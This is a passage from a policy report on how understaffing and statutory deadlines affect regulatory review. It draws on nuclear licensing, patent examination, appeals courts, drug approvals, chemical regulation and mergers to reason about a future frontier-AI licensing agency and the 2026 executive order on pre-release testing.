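| Vogtle 3 and 4 | Construction and operation | — | Nearly 4 years |
| NuScale's first design | The design only | 42 months | About 41 months |
| Kemmerer 1 | Construction only | 27 months | 18 months, or 22 with the final decision |
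| First BWRX-300 | Construction only | 18 months | 14 months |

The last row comes from an opinion piece, Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), which argues that the agency never needed so many people. The NRC had about 4,000 employees in 2010, during the Vogtle review, and about 2,500 in 2026, when it approved the BWRX-300, a small reactor design. The smaller agency was clearly faster, but the comparison is not entirely fair because Vogtle's licence covered operation as well as construction, whereas Kemmerer and the BWRX-300 still need operating licences. The agency was also handling a wave of applications when it reviewed Vogtle.

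### Faster reviews with fewer people

Congress and the President both pushed the NRC to speed up. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 directed the agency to work more efficiently, lowered its hourly fees for advanced reactors and gave it new powers to hire staff directly and pay them more. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to set limits of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for licence renewals. POWER magazine's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reports that caps on fees would enforce the limits, giving the agency a financial reason to finish on time. The order also directed the NRC to weigh the benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, so the standard for approval may have changed as well as the speed.

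Meanwhile, the NRC's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to Freedom Bunker, citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. About 740 people left and 270 joined. The NRC dismissed only four of those who left. Most of the rest retired or resigned, and a federal hiring freeze stopped the agency from replacing them. The White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut another 196 posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Bradley Crowell, one of the commissioners, told senators that the most senior experts were leaving and that interns and fellows would replace them, so the loss of expertise was probably worse than the headcount suggests.

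The new hiring powers had barely helped. GAO's *Nuclear Power* found that by July 2026 the NRC had used them only to give bonuses totalling $335,000 to 18 employees. The agency was still waiting for a planning tool that would show which skills it lacked. The NRC had told Congress in 2025 that it had made 27 direct hires since the previous October, but it may have used older powers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, most NRC jobs were already exempt from the ordinary federal hiring rules. The House bill for CAISI offers similar flexibility for 15 experts, and the NRC's experience suggests that permission to hire faster doesn't achieve much by itself.

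Despite the departures, reviews got faster. An NRC official said at the Kemmerer ceremony that the agency had finished seven advanced reactor reviews in recent years, all on time or early (Cowboy State Daily, *Full Speed Ahead*, 2026). Another official said AI tools had cut months off reviews (Graham, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, 2026). In October 2026 the NRC also began letting applicants reuse test data from the Energy and Defense Departments, which should avoid some repeated work. Opponents feared that reviewers would rely too heavily on agencies that wanted the reactors built, but the NRC said it would still evaluate each project independently.

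These results are good evidence that an agency can lose a sixth of its staff without immediately becoming slower, but they don't show that it could handle many applications at once. Crowell told the same Senate hearing that the NRC could meet its aggressive goals because it was "pretty much in a one-at-a-time framework", and that several applications at once for different technologies would be harder (EIN Presswire, *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*). This is consistent with queueing theory, since a single application never has to wait behind another. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, thinks that simpler procedures will make up for the missing staff. GAO considered it too soon to tell, and it probably will be until several large applications arrive together.

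### What the history can prove, and what is different about AI

The American nuclear industry stopped growing only once, and falling demand, higher interest rates, new environmental reviews and the Three Mile Island accident all came within a few years of each other. One country's history cannot show exactly how much each contributed, and comparing countries introduces new differences. But the dates and magnitudes rule out some explanations. The accident came too late to have stopped reactor orders, and the licensing pause was too short to account for decades without new plants. By 1970 applicants were waiting an extra six months for permits, which equals only about 5% of the increase in construction times that followed.

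Regulation could still have been a major cause of the halt because of what it required of builders. If so, hiring more reviewers in 1975 would have helped only a little, and some of the faster approvals would have gone to utilities that no longer wanted the plants.

The same shortage could matter far more for AI because developers finish models quickly. An extra six months of waiting adds about 10% to a reactor project that takes five years, but it doubles the time to release a model that takes six months to build. A reactor that opens a year late can still run for 60 years. If the best models keep improving by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, one that waited 14 months for approval would be about 16 points behind where the frontier would otherwise be, and its developer might decide not to release it.

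The number of applications also makes frontier AI harder to license than reactors. The NRC has lately handled large reactor applications almost one at a time with about 2,500 employees, though most of them do other work, such as overseeing existing plants. An AI agency could receive 20 applications a year, and CAISI's budget for fiscal 2026 could support about 33 people.

Changing the rules midway should do less damage to an AI company than it did to the utilities, unless the company has to repeat long training runs each time. A half-built reactor has no other use, so a new rule can waste billions of dollars. If the government refuses to approve a model, the developer may lose the cost of one training run, which can be very large, but it can use the same data centre to train a different model.

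The two cases are most alike in their rapid technical change. The AEC had to review reactors five times larger than any people had experience with, and its reviewers found problems that existing tests couldn't settle. AI evaluators face the same difficulty with nearly every new generation of models. Demand is also closer to what it was in the late 1960s than in the late 1970s, since AI companies are racing to build more. A queue does the most harm when applicants are eager to build, so the AEC's overloaded reviewers of 1965 to 1970 are a better guide to AI licensing than the long halt in construction.

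## Whether overloaded reviewers slow down or lower their standards

The AEC's overloaded reviewers took longer over each construction permit in the late 1960s. They may also have checked each reactor less carefully, but nobody can tell from waiting times alone. Measuring how overload affects decisions requires thousands of similar cases and an outside reason why some reviewers had less time than others. Patent offices and courts come closest to providing both. In most of the studies below, hurried reviewers kept deciding cases and leaned towards whichever decision took less work.

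### Promotions that cut an examiner's time

An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office decides whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious. Applicants may wait years for an answer, but the examiner averages only about 19 hours on each application. In that time she reads it, searches earlier patents and publications (the "prior art"), writes up her objections and responds to the applicant's arguments. The law presumes that the invention deserves a patent, so she has to grant one unless she can find and explain a reason not to.

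The patent office gives examiners more hours per application in complicated fields, but fewer as they become more senior. Each promotion cuts the allowance by roughly 10% to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at pay grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours per application and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. For compound tools, the figures are 19.7 and 10.2. "I'm essentially fighting for my life," a junior examiner told consultants working for the office in 2010.

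*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) uses these promotions as a natural experiment. It matches 1.4 million applications, filed from March 2001 onwards and given a final decision by July 2012, to staff lists covering about 9,000 examiners. It compares each examiner with herself before and after promotion, so the results don't depend on whether the office tends to promote lenient people. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so the applications an examiner receives shouldn't improve just because she has been promoted.

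Patent examiners' grant rates rose after every promotion. By GS-14, an examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher than her own rate at GS-7. The office's overall grant rate was 68%. When Frakes and Wasserman also accounted for years of experience, the increase was 10.3 points. They calculated that if every examiner had as much time as those at GS-7, the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

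Changes in how examiners worked also suggest that they were short of time. Obviousness rejections take the longest because the examiner usually has to combine several earlier documents. Between GS-7 and GS-14, these fell by about five percentage points as a share of all rejections, while quicker kinds of rejection held roughly steady. Examiners also contributed a smaller share of the prior art listed on the patents they issued.

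The extra patents also seem to have been weaker. About 172,000 of the patents belonged to inventors who had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents from GS-14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to succeed in both places than those from GS-7 examiners.

The most serious rival explanation is reduced supervision. At GS-14 an examiner can sign off her own decisions, so she may have become careless rather than hurried. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions that brought no formal change in supervision, and they gradually fell while examiners stayed at the same grade. After nine years at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate was more than five percentage points lower than just after her promotion. That decline fits an examiner who was learning to find good objections in less time much better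 than one who had stopped trying. The study still can't rule out that supervisors informally relaxed their oversight at the lower grades.

The results also challenge Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat's earlier finding, based on about 10,000 applications filed in January 2001, that experienced examiners granted more patents. Frakes and Wasserman attribute much of this pattern to promotions and to differences between examiners hired in different years. This is fairly good news for a licensing agency that wants to keep experienced staff, as long as managers don't cancel the benefit by giving them more files.

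Some patent lawyers reject the premise that bad patents are a major problem. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) quotes one critic who thought it irrational to expect perfection for $10,000 to $20,000 and believed later challenges were rigged against patent owners. This is a reasonable objection to counting every patent invalidated in a later challenge as an examiner's mistake, but it is a weaker objection to the comparison with Europe and Japan, and it doesn't explain why the same examiner grants more patents after a promotion.

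Nor does the study prove that the office should give examiners more time. If the budget is *R*, an hour of examination costs *h*, and each application gets *a* hours, the office can process at most

*x* = *R* / (*ah*)

applications. Doubling *a* halves *x* unless Congress or applicants provide more money. Frakes and Wasserman do suspect that the office leans too far towards speed, since outsiders can easily count a backlog but can't easily measure the quality of a decision.

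### Why an overloaded patent office gains by granting

Time pressure affects individual examiners, but the patent office's managers have a separate reason to favour approval. They can never reject an application for good, because an applicant who receives a "final" rejection can file again and restart the process. When Frakes and Wasserman (2015) wrote *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?*, the office had a backlog of more than 600,000 applications, nearly 40% of them repeats. The office could prevent many repeats by granting patents sooner.

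Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the patent office was granting patents to keep its backlog down. They used data on 4.7 million applications and looked at a period when the office's resources deteriorated. Repeat applications had always been more common in some technologies than in others. If the office was granting patents to avoid repeats, it should have lowered its standards most where they were most common. Frakes and Wasserman found this pattern, with the office favoring fields such as software, information storage, surgical instruments and genetics.

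This evidence is good but less convincing than the study of promotions. Software and genetics changed enormously over those years, and so did the law on what people could patent. Frakes and Wasserman checked for changes in the law and in the mix of applications, but comparing whole industries leaves more room for other explanations than comparing one examiner at two pay grades.

The patent office also had a financial reason to grant more patents. Congress switched it to funding from fees in 1991, according to Techdirt's *Shocked, Shocked To Learn The Patent Office Is Structurally Designed To Approve*, and it collects some of its fees only after it grants a patent. In Senate testimony, Wasserman explained that an office with a budget shortfall can raise money by granting more patents, both immediately and later through renewal fees. She cited her 2013 study with Frakes, which found that the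 office granted more patents when it was financially strained.

In a 2017 proposal for the Hamilton Project, Frakes and Wasserman recommended changing the fee schedule, limiting repeat applications and giving examiners more time. Giving examiners more time would help them find reasons to reject applications, but without the other changes, managers would still benefit from approvals whenever money ran short.

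### Appeals courts flooded with immigration cases

In February 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals, the Justice Department body that reviews deportation orders. The board soon let single members decide most cases, instead of the usual panels of three, and let them uphold a deportation without giving reasons. Its output doubled almost immediately. It also ruled against immigrants more often, and many more of them appealed to the federal courts.

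Most of these appeals went to two regional appeals courts, the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California. Their caseloads rose by more than 40%, while the other circuits saw much smaller increases. In *Lightened Scrutiny*, Huang (2011) examined ordinary civil appeals, such as contract, copyright and employment disputes, which had nothing to do with immigration and came up through different courts. If their outcomes changed only in the two circuits with the large increases, the extra workload was the likely reason.

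Before the surge, the Second Circuit reversed or sent back about 10% of the civil decisions it reviewed, and the Ninth about 13%. Three years into the surge, both rates had fallen by about four percentage points. Rates in the other circuits stayed fairly flat. The drop persisted when Huang left out cases involving people without lawyers and cases involving the federal government, whose lawyers were also busy with immigration appeals.

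Something similar had already happened in the Second Circuit, where five of the 13 judgeships were vacant by early 1998 and the chief judge had declared an emergency. Reversals fell as the vacancies built up, then recovered after the Senate filled four of the seats later that year. Political change can't easily explain both the fall and the recovery, because the departures and the new appointments each raised the court's share of Democratic appointees.

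Judges had suggested several reasons why a busy court would side with the court below. A court usually has to research and write a careful opinion to reverse a decision, but it can affirm one much more briefly. It can also refuse to consider an argument that the losing side failed to raise properly at trial, which saves time and favours the winner. Huang couldn't tell which reason mattered most because he couldn't observe individual judges or their staff.

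His results come from just two flooded courts, and they don't establish that the extra affirmances were mistakes. An appeals court's main advantage over a trial judge is more time to think. When it loses that time, it may be right to trust the trial judge more, and reversing as often as before could create new errors. Judge Richard Posner, who once thought heavy caseloads had made appeals courts more deferential, later wrote that the courts had coped "relatively painlessly" by holding fewer oral arguments and publishing fewer opinions, and he had no impression that quality had fallen. But an impression is weak evidence against a change of four points, which a judge handling one case at a time would hardly notice.

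The immigration system itself remained overloaded. *Abandoning Deportation Adjudication*, a *Stanford Law Review* article, describes immigration adjudicators as under extraordinary pressure to rush, even if that means ignoring important evidence, and argues that the federal courts provide a necessary check. Huang's findings suggest a problem with relying on that check, because an agency that hurries its decisions can generate so many appeals that the courts look less closely at their other cases.

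### Judges who start too many cases at once

Reviewers can also slow down without receiving more cases, if they work on too many at once. In *The Inefficiency of Worker Time Use* (2015), Decio Coviello, Andrea Ichino and Nicola Persico studied Italian judges who received similar workloads through random assignment. They found that judges who juggled more trials at once took longer to complete their cases than those who concentrated on a few until they finished them. The share of decisions that the parties appealed did not rise, so juggling seems to have caused delay without a loss of quality. Appeals are an imperfect measure of quality, however, since a party may appeal a good decision or accept a bad one to avoid more expense.

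Most of the delay comes from working on several reviews at once. Suppose one team has three AI models to review and each needs 46 days of work. If the team reviews them one at a time, it finishes on days 46, 92 and 138, for an average of 92. If it switches to a different model every day, it finishes on days 136, 137 and 138, for an average of 137. Switching delays the first two reviews by 90 and 45 days and doesn't speed up the third. In practice, the team would also lose time recalling where it had stopped.

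An AI agency would be especially prone to juggling, or working on many reviews at once. In a companion paper, Coviello, Ichino and Persico modelled workers whose clients each lobby them to start on their own project, and found that this leads the workers to juggle. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would all have the access to ask why their review hadn't started. Evaluators who start every review at once can truthfully tell each company that work is under way, but almost all the companies will wait longer than if the reviews were done one at a time. It still makes sense for evaluators to switch to another review while a developer fixes a problem.

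### When overload produces delay and when it produces leniency

The table compares the cases so far. The immigration board is the only one whose political leaders ordered the change, so its results reflect policy as well as workload.

| Reviewers | Source of pressure | Decision that takes less work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patent examiners | Fewer hours after promotion | Grant the patent | Grant rate up by 10 to 19 points |
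| US appeals courts | Over 40% more cases | Uphold the lower court | Reversal rate down by about four points |
| Board of Immigration Appeals | Order to clear 56,000 cases | Uphold the deportation | More rulings against immigrants |
| Italian judges | Many trials open at once | No clear difference | Longer trials |

Overloaded reviewers favour the easier decision, so they are lenient only if approval is easier than refusal. For example, hurried reviewers benefited patent applicants but harmed immigrants.

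For an AI licence, this would depend largely on whether the agency has to prove that a model is dangerous or the developer has to prove that it is safe. Suppose that 20 models a year need a licence, two of them are dangerous, and the agency must approve any model in which it can't find a serious problem. If evaluators take an average of 30 days to find the problem in a dangerous model, as in the earlier example, halving a 46-day review would raise the number of dangerous models approved per decade from about four to about nine.

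Now suppose the developer must prove its model safe, and evaluators need 30 days on average to confirm a sound safety case, again with wide variation. With the same cut in review time, dangerous models would still go unapproved, but the number of safe models turned away would rise from about four a year to more than eight. So the same staff shortage could speed up AI under one law and slow it down under another.

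Refusing a large AI company would rarely be easy, even under the second law, because the agency might have to defend its decision in court. Approving a doubtful model could be just as unattractive. When both decisions take a lot of work or carry a lot of risk, an official may ask for more information and leave the file open. The patent examiner is much less free to do this because of how the office measures her performance.

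Examiners earn credits at set stages of an application, including its final disposal, and have to meet a quota that managers check every two weeks. Appeals judges face milder pressure, as they have to explain overdue opinions to colleagues. Posner warned that judges who think others judge them only on speed will work faster and decide worse. An AI agency with 20 files a year probably wouldn't set quotas for individual evaluators, but Congress could easily count how many models were waiting and for how long. This kind of pressure leads reviewers to rush decisions they would otherwise delay, as seems to happen with drug approvals near a deadline.

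Blame influences reviewers more when they make few decisions and each one is widely known. If the Patent Office wrongly grants a patent, it hurts competitors and customers who may never trace the harm to the examiner, whereas a wrongly rejected applicant knows whom to complain about. Someone wrongly deported has little power to punish the board. An AI company that was refused approval would complain immediately and loudly, to the White House if necessary, while the potential victims of a dangerous model would not yet know who they were. That should incline an overloaded AI agency to approve models.

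A disaster would suddenly reverse this. If a licensed model helped someone carry out a serious attack, the officials who approved it would have to explain themselves to Congress, and their successors would have good reason to delay decisions on every doubtful application. The NRC reacted similarly after Three Mile Island. An AI agency could therefore go from approving models too quickly to approving them too slowly after its first major failure, even if its staffing stayed the same.

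The right to reapply also gives officials a reason to approve, because a refused application can return as another review. Suppose the three-team agency from the queueing example refuses a share *r* of everything it reviews and every refused developer files again. Then 20 original applications a year become 20/(1 − *r*) reviews. If the agency refuses one in ten, it must do about 22 reviews, and the average wait rises from 64 days to about 155. If it refuses one in six, it must do 24, its full capacity, and the queue keeps growing. These figures assume that a repeat review takes as long as the original. If evaluators had to check only what the developer had changed, refusals would add much less work.

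A limit on repeat applications, like the one Frakes and Wasserman propose for patents, would work badly for AI. An inventor who files again is often arguing over the same invention, but a developer who has repaired its safeguards has a safer model, which the agency should want to review. Charging developers the full cost of each repeat review, or requiring them to show what they have fixed, would discourage hopeless applications without blocking useful ones.

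AI officials would also have a middle option that patent examiners lack. They could approve a model for a limited group of users, as the Commerce Department initially did with Mythos 5. A restricted release partly placates the developer and exposes officials to less blame than a full approval. If it also took less work than a complete review, an overloaded agency might come to use it for almost every model.

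### From thousands of routine decisions to a few dozen large ones

The sizes of these effects almost certainly don't carry over to AI. A patent examiner spends about 19 hours on an application, working largely alone. Ten evaluators who spent 46 days on a model would put in roughly 2,600 working hours. They could check each other's work, and their superiors would read the result before it reached OpenAI. Losing a tenth of their hours might do less harm than losing a tenth of an examiner's, or it might do more if it removed the one specialist who knew how to test for biological weapons.

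Overloaded AI regulators would probably take similar shortcuts. Patent examiners with less time did less of their own searching and made fewer of the rejections that take the most time. Government testers of AI models have already skipped long, realistic tasks when launch dates were close. A hurried agency might therefore complete all the quick tests and issue an approval that looks normal on paper, without checking for dangers that take weeks to find.

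Mistakes would be harder to correct in AI than in patents. Lemley has argued that the Patent Office needn't examine every application thoroughly, because few patents ever matter and courts can examine those few in detail. Frakes and Wasserman disagree about the costs. They estimate that giving all examiners as much time per application as GS-7 examiners get would save more in lawsuits than it added to the payroll. Lemley's argument is weaker still for AI, because nearly every model that needed a licence would matter, and no court can recall the copies once a developer publishes a model's weights.

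Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether an AI agency had lowered its standards. Suppose overload raised its approval rate from 54% to 73%, about the difference between patent examiners at GS-7 and GS-14. A researcher would need about 100 decisions from before the overload and 100 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with the usual statistical test. At 20 decisions a year, collecting them would take ten years. Detecting a change as small as the one Huang found, from 13% to 9%, would take almost a century. Over such periods, the models, tests and officials would all change several times.

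The agency could learn sooner by having a second team repeat some of its reviews without knowing the original result. If the teams often disagreed, or the second team found dangers that the first had missed, managers would have direct evidence that reviews were too short. But repeating two of 20 reviews a year would add 10% to the workload, and an agency close to full capacity would struggle to take that on.

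## Statutory deadlines and automatic approval

When an agency builds up a long backlog, legislators often give it a deadline for each decision, known as a shot clock. A deadline doesn't add evaluators. If an agency can finish 16 reviews a year and Congress orders it to decide each of 20 applications within 60 days, it will still finish 16 unless it does less work on each. The penalty for being late determines what happens to the other four.

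### What happens when the agency is late

Some deadlines carry no formal penalty. The FDA aims to decide most standard drug applications within ten months, but if it misses that goal, the company keeps waiting.

Other deadlines allow the applicant to sue, but this helps less when the agency is late with everybody. In 1991 the generic drug maker Barr Laboratories asked a federal appeals court to enforce a 180-day deadline for generic approvals. The court agreed that the FDA had broken the law but declined to order a faster decision, because moving Barr up the queue would have moved its competitors back.

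A law can also make the agency refund the applicant's fee when it misses a deadline, as Congress did for new chemicals in 2016. For an understaffed agency the penalty is rather perverse, since it takes away money that could have paid for reviewers. The refund is also poor compensation if the delay costs the applicant far more than the fee.

Under deemed approval, an application is approved automatically once the deadline passes. Some laws instead let the applicant go ahead when a waiting period ends, without government approval, much as a company's share registration can take effect after 20 days. The difference matters because the government can usually still sue after a waiting period expires.

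Automatic refusal is less common. If the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission doesn't act within 30 days on a request to reconsider its approval of a gas pipeline, the objector can treat the request as denied and go to court. For years the commission prevented this by issuing brief orders that gave it more time, and pipeline companies could start building while landowners waited. A federal appeals court ended the practice in 2020. An AI developer might also welcome automatic refusal as a way to get to court, but a judge would have little evidence to review if no evaluator had examined the model.

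### How agencies stop the clock

An agency that can't meet a deadline can often postpone it. It might declare the application incomplete, so that the clock never starts, or ask for more information and stop the clock until the applicant answers.

Suppose the agency has 30 days to decide and sends a question on day 25, and the developer takes 15 days to reply. The decision is due on day 45 if the clock pauses until the reply arrives, or on day 70 if the clock then restarts from zero. An understaffed agency therefore has a reason to ask questions late, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it needed the answer or more time.

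A regulator facing a deadline can also invite the applicant to withdraw and file again. The Clean Water Act gives states up to a year to decide whether a dam meets their water standards, and a state that takes longer loses the authority to decide. California and Oregon agreed with PacifiCorp, which owned dams on the Klamath River, that the company would withdraw and resubmit its request every year. PacifiCorp did this for about a decade, often by sending little more than a letter. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the states had given up their authority, because they could not use the arrangement to avoid the one-year limit.

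PacifiCorp had its own reasons for agreeing, but applicants often agree to extensions because they expect a refusal otherwise. The FDA has a more formal procedure. If it isn't ready to approve a drug, it can send a "complete response letter" listing the problems. The letter counts as a decision under the target date, and when the company resubmits, it gets a new date two or six months away. An agency can therefore have an excellent record on deadlines while some applicants wait for years.

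### Mergers

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, they may complete the deal. An agency with concerns can send a "second request" for documents, which extends the waiting period until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied. After that, the government normally has to persuade a court to block the merger.

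In practice the waits are often longer. The buyer can withdraw its notice and refile within two business days without paying again, which gives the agency another 30 days to decide whether it needs a second request. Companies also sign timing agreements promising not to close for some months, because they would rather negotiate than face a lawsuit. Dechert, a law firm that tracks major merger investigations, has found that they take about a year on average.

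In fiscal 2021, filings rose from 1,637 to 3,520, while second requests rose only from 48 to 65. The share of deals that the agencies investigated in depth therefore fell from about 3% to about 2%. One would expect such a drop if the number of investigators stayed fixed. It doesn't prove that the agencies missed harmful deals, because some of the additional deals may have been less worrying.

In August 2021 the FTC began sending letters to some companies whose waiting periods were about to end, warning that its investigation was still open and that they would close their deals at their own risk. The letters couldn't extend the deadline, but the FTC used them to try to get some of the effect of an extension by making companies worry about a later lawsuit.

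Such a lawsuit is hard to win. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, then sued in 2020 to undo both purchases. In November 2025, 13 years after the first purchase, a federal judge ruled that the agency had failed to prove that the company, by then called Meta, still held a monopoly. AI evaluators who ran out of time could face a similar problem if they found a danger after thousands of businesses had begun to rely on a model.

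Automatic approval when a regulator does not act by the deadline is still reasonable for mergers, because most are harmless and a court can sometimes order a company to sell what it bought.

### Mobile-phone masts

Mast permits come from thousands of local governments, many with only a few planning staff. In 1996 Congress told them to decide on applications within a "reasonable period of time". By 2009 the wireless industry had counted more than 3,300 pending applications, of which about 760 had waited over a year and 180 over three years. The industry collected these figures to support its case for deadlines, and they don't show how many applications were incomplete or unusually contentious.

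The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then set limits of 90 days for adding equipment to an existing structure and 150 days for a new one. A company could sue if the local government was late, but it didn't automatically win, because the local government could argue that it had good reasons for taking longer. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's authority to set the limits in 2013.

The FCC went further for small changes to existing towers. In 2012 Congress had ordered local governments to approve changes that didn't substantially alter a tower's size. Under a 2014 FCC rule, an application for such a change counts as granted if the local government hasn't decided within 60 days and the company notifies it. The rule covers only modest changes, such as an antenna that makes a tower about 10% or 20 feet taller, so a mistaken approval wouldn't do much harm.

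A local government can stop the 60-day clock by telling the company within 30 days what is missing from its application. If the new documents are still incomplete, the government has ten days to object again, but it can't raise new omissions. This makes it much harder to gain time with a series of late questions.

In 2018 the FCC set new deadlines for local governments to decide on applications for small cells, the compact antennas that companies attach to street lights and utility poles. Local governments had 60 days if the structure already existed and 90 days if it didn't. Companies often file for dozens of small cells together, and local officials worried that a batch would overwhelm them. The FCC kept the same deadlines for batches but acknowledged that a local government could defend a delay in court if a batch had overloaded its staff. It declined to make approval automatic.

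That exception addresses an agency working at full capacity more directly than most deadline laws do, but it leaves a judge to decide, after the delay, whether the government had hired enough people.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 is the most useful comparison for AI because Congress later changed what happens when the regulator doesn't act in time, while keeping the same basic deadline. The original act required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The EPA could extend the review to 180 days. If it took no action before the review period ended, the company could start production.

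The EPA had to find a reason to intervene, often with little information. GAO reported in 2005 that only about 15% of the notices included health or safety test data, so reviewers relied heavily on what they knew about chemicals with similar structures. The agency had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals it had reviewed, or roughly 11%. The rest were not necessarily safe, since for many of them the EPA lacked strong enough evidence to justify holding them back.

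In June 2016 Congress amended the law to require a decision on every new chemical. A company now had to wait until the EPA either found that the chemical was unlikely to present an unreasonable risk or imposed restrictions to deal with the risk. If the EPA missed the deadline, it still had to finish the review, and it had to refund the fee unless the company had caused the delay.

A backlog formed almost immediately. By January 2017 the EPA had about 600 cases under review, twice its usual number, and it took until August to bring the total back down. GAO later found that from 2017 to 2022 the agency typically completed fewer than 10% of these reviews within 90 days. Companies often agreed to suspend the deadline because the EPA might otherwise restrict their chemical.

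The new default doesn't fully explain the delays, because the amended law also gave reviewers more to do. They had to consider a chemical's reasonably foreseeable uses as well as those the company intended. GAO also criticised the EPA for failing to plan what staff and skills the work would need. Even so, the change in default made the shortage visible, because a reviewer with too little time or evidence now caused a delay that companies complained about. Before 2016, the same reviewer could have let the deadline pass, and the chemical would have gone on sale.

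A licensing law that made AI developers wait would probably have the same effect. It would also put more pressure on Congress to pay for evaluators, since companies would want quicker decisions. If applications were approved automatically when the regulator missed its deadline, companies would have much less reason to ask for more evaluators.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The FDA can miss a drug-review target without automatically approving the drug, refunding the fee or losing a lawsuit. The targets still influence its decisions because the agency agreed to them in exchange for fees from drug companies, and Congress reconsiders the arrangement every five years.

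In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that once the FDA had target dates for its reviews, approvals bunched in the weeks before those dates. Drugs approved in the last two months before the target had 5.5 times the odds of a company later withdrawing them for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

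The estimates were very imprecise because companies withdraw so few drugs. The 95% confidence interval for the withdrawal odds ratio ran from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, the estimated odds ratio would imply a withdrawal rate of about 10% for drugs approved near the deadline, with an interval of 2.6% to 36%.

In a letter to the same journal, FDA officials disputed some of the study's approval dates and drug classifications, and said the agency's own data showed no significant difference in safety. With so few withdrawals, moving one or two drugs between the groups could change the result considerably. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data but maintained their conclusion. In their larger 2012 study, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before the deadline. Their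 evidence from the FDA's advisory committees also suggested that deadlines cut short discussion late in a review.

The difficulty of some drugs doesn't seem to fully explain the 2008 result. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, which would make their reviews more likely to be unfinished as the deadline approaches. But if difficulty were the whole explanation, the drugs in the comparison group that were approved after the deadline should have been at least as dangerous as those approved just before it.

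Lauren Cohen, Umit Gürün and Danielle Li (2021) avoided part of this problem in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* by studying dates that have little to do with a drug's complexity. They found that approvals in several countries surged in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these periods later had more reported hospitalisations, life-threatening reactions and deaths. Cohen and colleagues suggest that reviewers were hurrying to finish pending work. Reports of side effects are an imperfect measure of safety because they depend partly on how many people take a drug and how carefully doctors report problems. But the surges show that officials can speed up approvals even when no law requires it.

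I find the evidence that deadlines change when drugs are approved very strong, and the evidence that they make drugs less safe fairly good but less certain. The finding about late discussion is probably the most relevant to AI, because evaluators in the voluntary tests of AI models most often ran out of time for the final version, and a deadline would leave less time for the same part of the review.

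### How 90 days became up to 30

The June 2026 executive order, EO 14409, sets a period for government testing but doesn't create a licence. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, earlier drafts would have asked developers for 90 days of access to their models before release. The White House abandoned that version a few weeks before the President signed a weaker one, which asks for "up to" 30 days.

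David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to Trump who had lobbied against the earlier draft, called the change "a game changer" because AI companies could now comply without delaying their releases. He also said officials had agreed to apply the order only to models, such as Mythos, with a major advance in cyber abilities, and not to every new version.

His argument about delay is plausible. A developer that already spends a month on its own final tests could give the government access during that month, but 90 days would be much harder to fit in. If every release were delayed by the full 90 days, the best public model would score about 3.5 points lower on Epoch AI's index than it otherwise would, compared with 1.2 points lower for a 30-day delay.

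The shorter window also gives evaluators less time to find problems. If finding a hidden danger takes 30 days on average, as in the earlier examples, they would miss it 5% of the time in 90 days and 37% of the time in 30. A window of "up to" 30 days could also last only ten. The European code treats four weeks of testing as appropriate, which would fit within the full 30 days but leave almost no time to check a fix.

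Critics complained mainly that companies could ignore the order. *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), from the office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, called it a step in the right direction but said its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". Senator Mark Warner, like Gottheimer, a Democrat, said in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that the administration was bringing back protections it had dismantled in its first year. He supported putting the NSA in charge of classified testing but worried that officials might use their access to pressure companies for political reasons.

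Others were relieved that the order was voluntary. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it tried to avoid the "deeply concerning implications" of mandatory licensing, though he shared Warner's worry about political punishment.

The order is under 1,200 words long and leaves a lot for agencies to decide. They have to develop the classified benchmarks for cyber ability that determine which models the scheme covers. Participating developers are asked to share those models with the government before giving them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the order contains no public criteria for choosing these partners. AI companies also have considerable influence over which models are covered.

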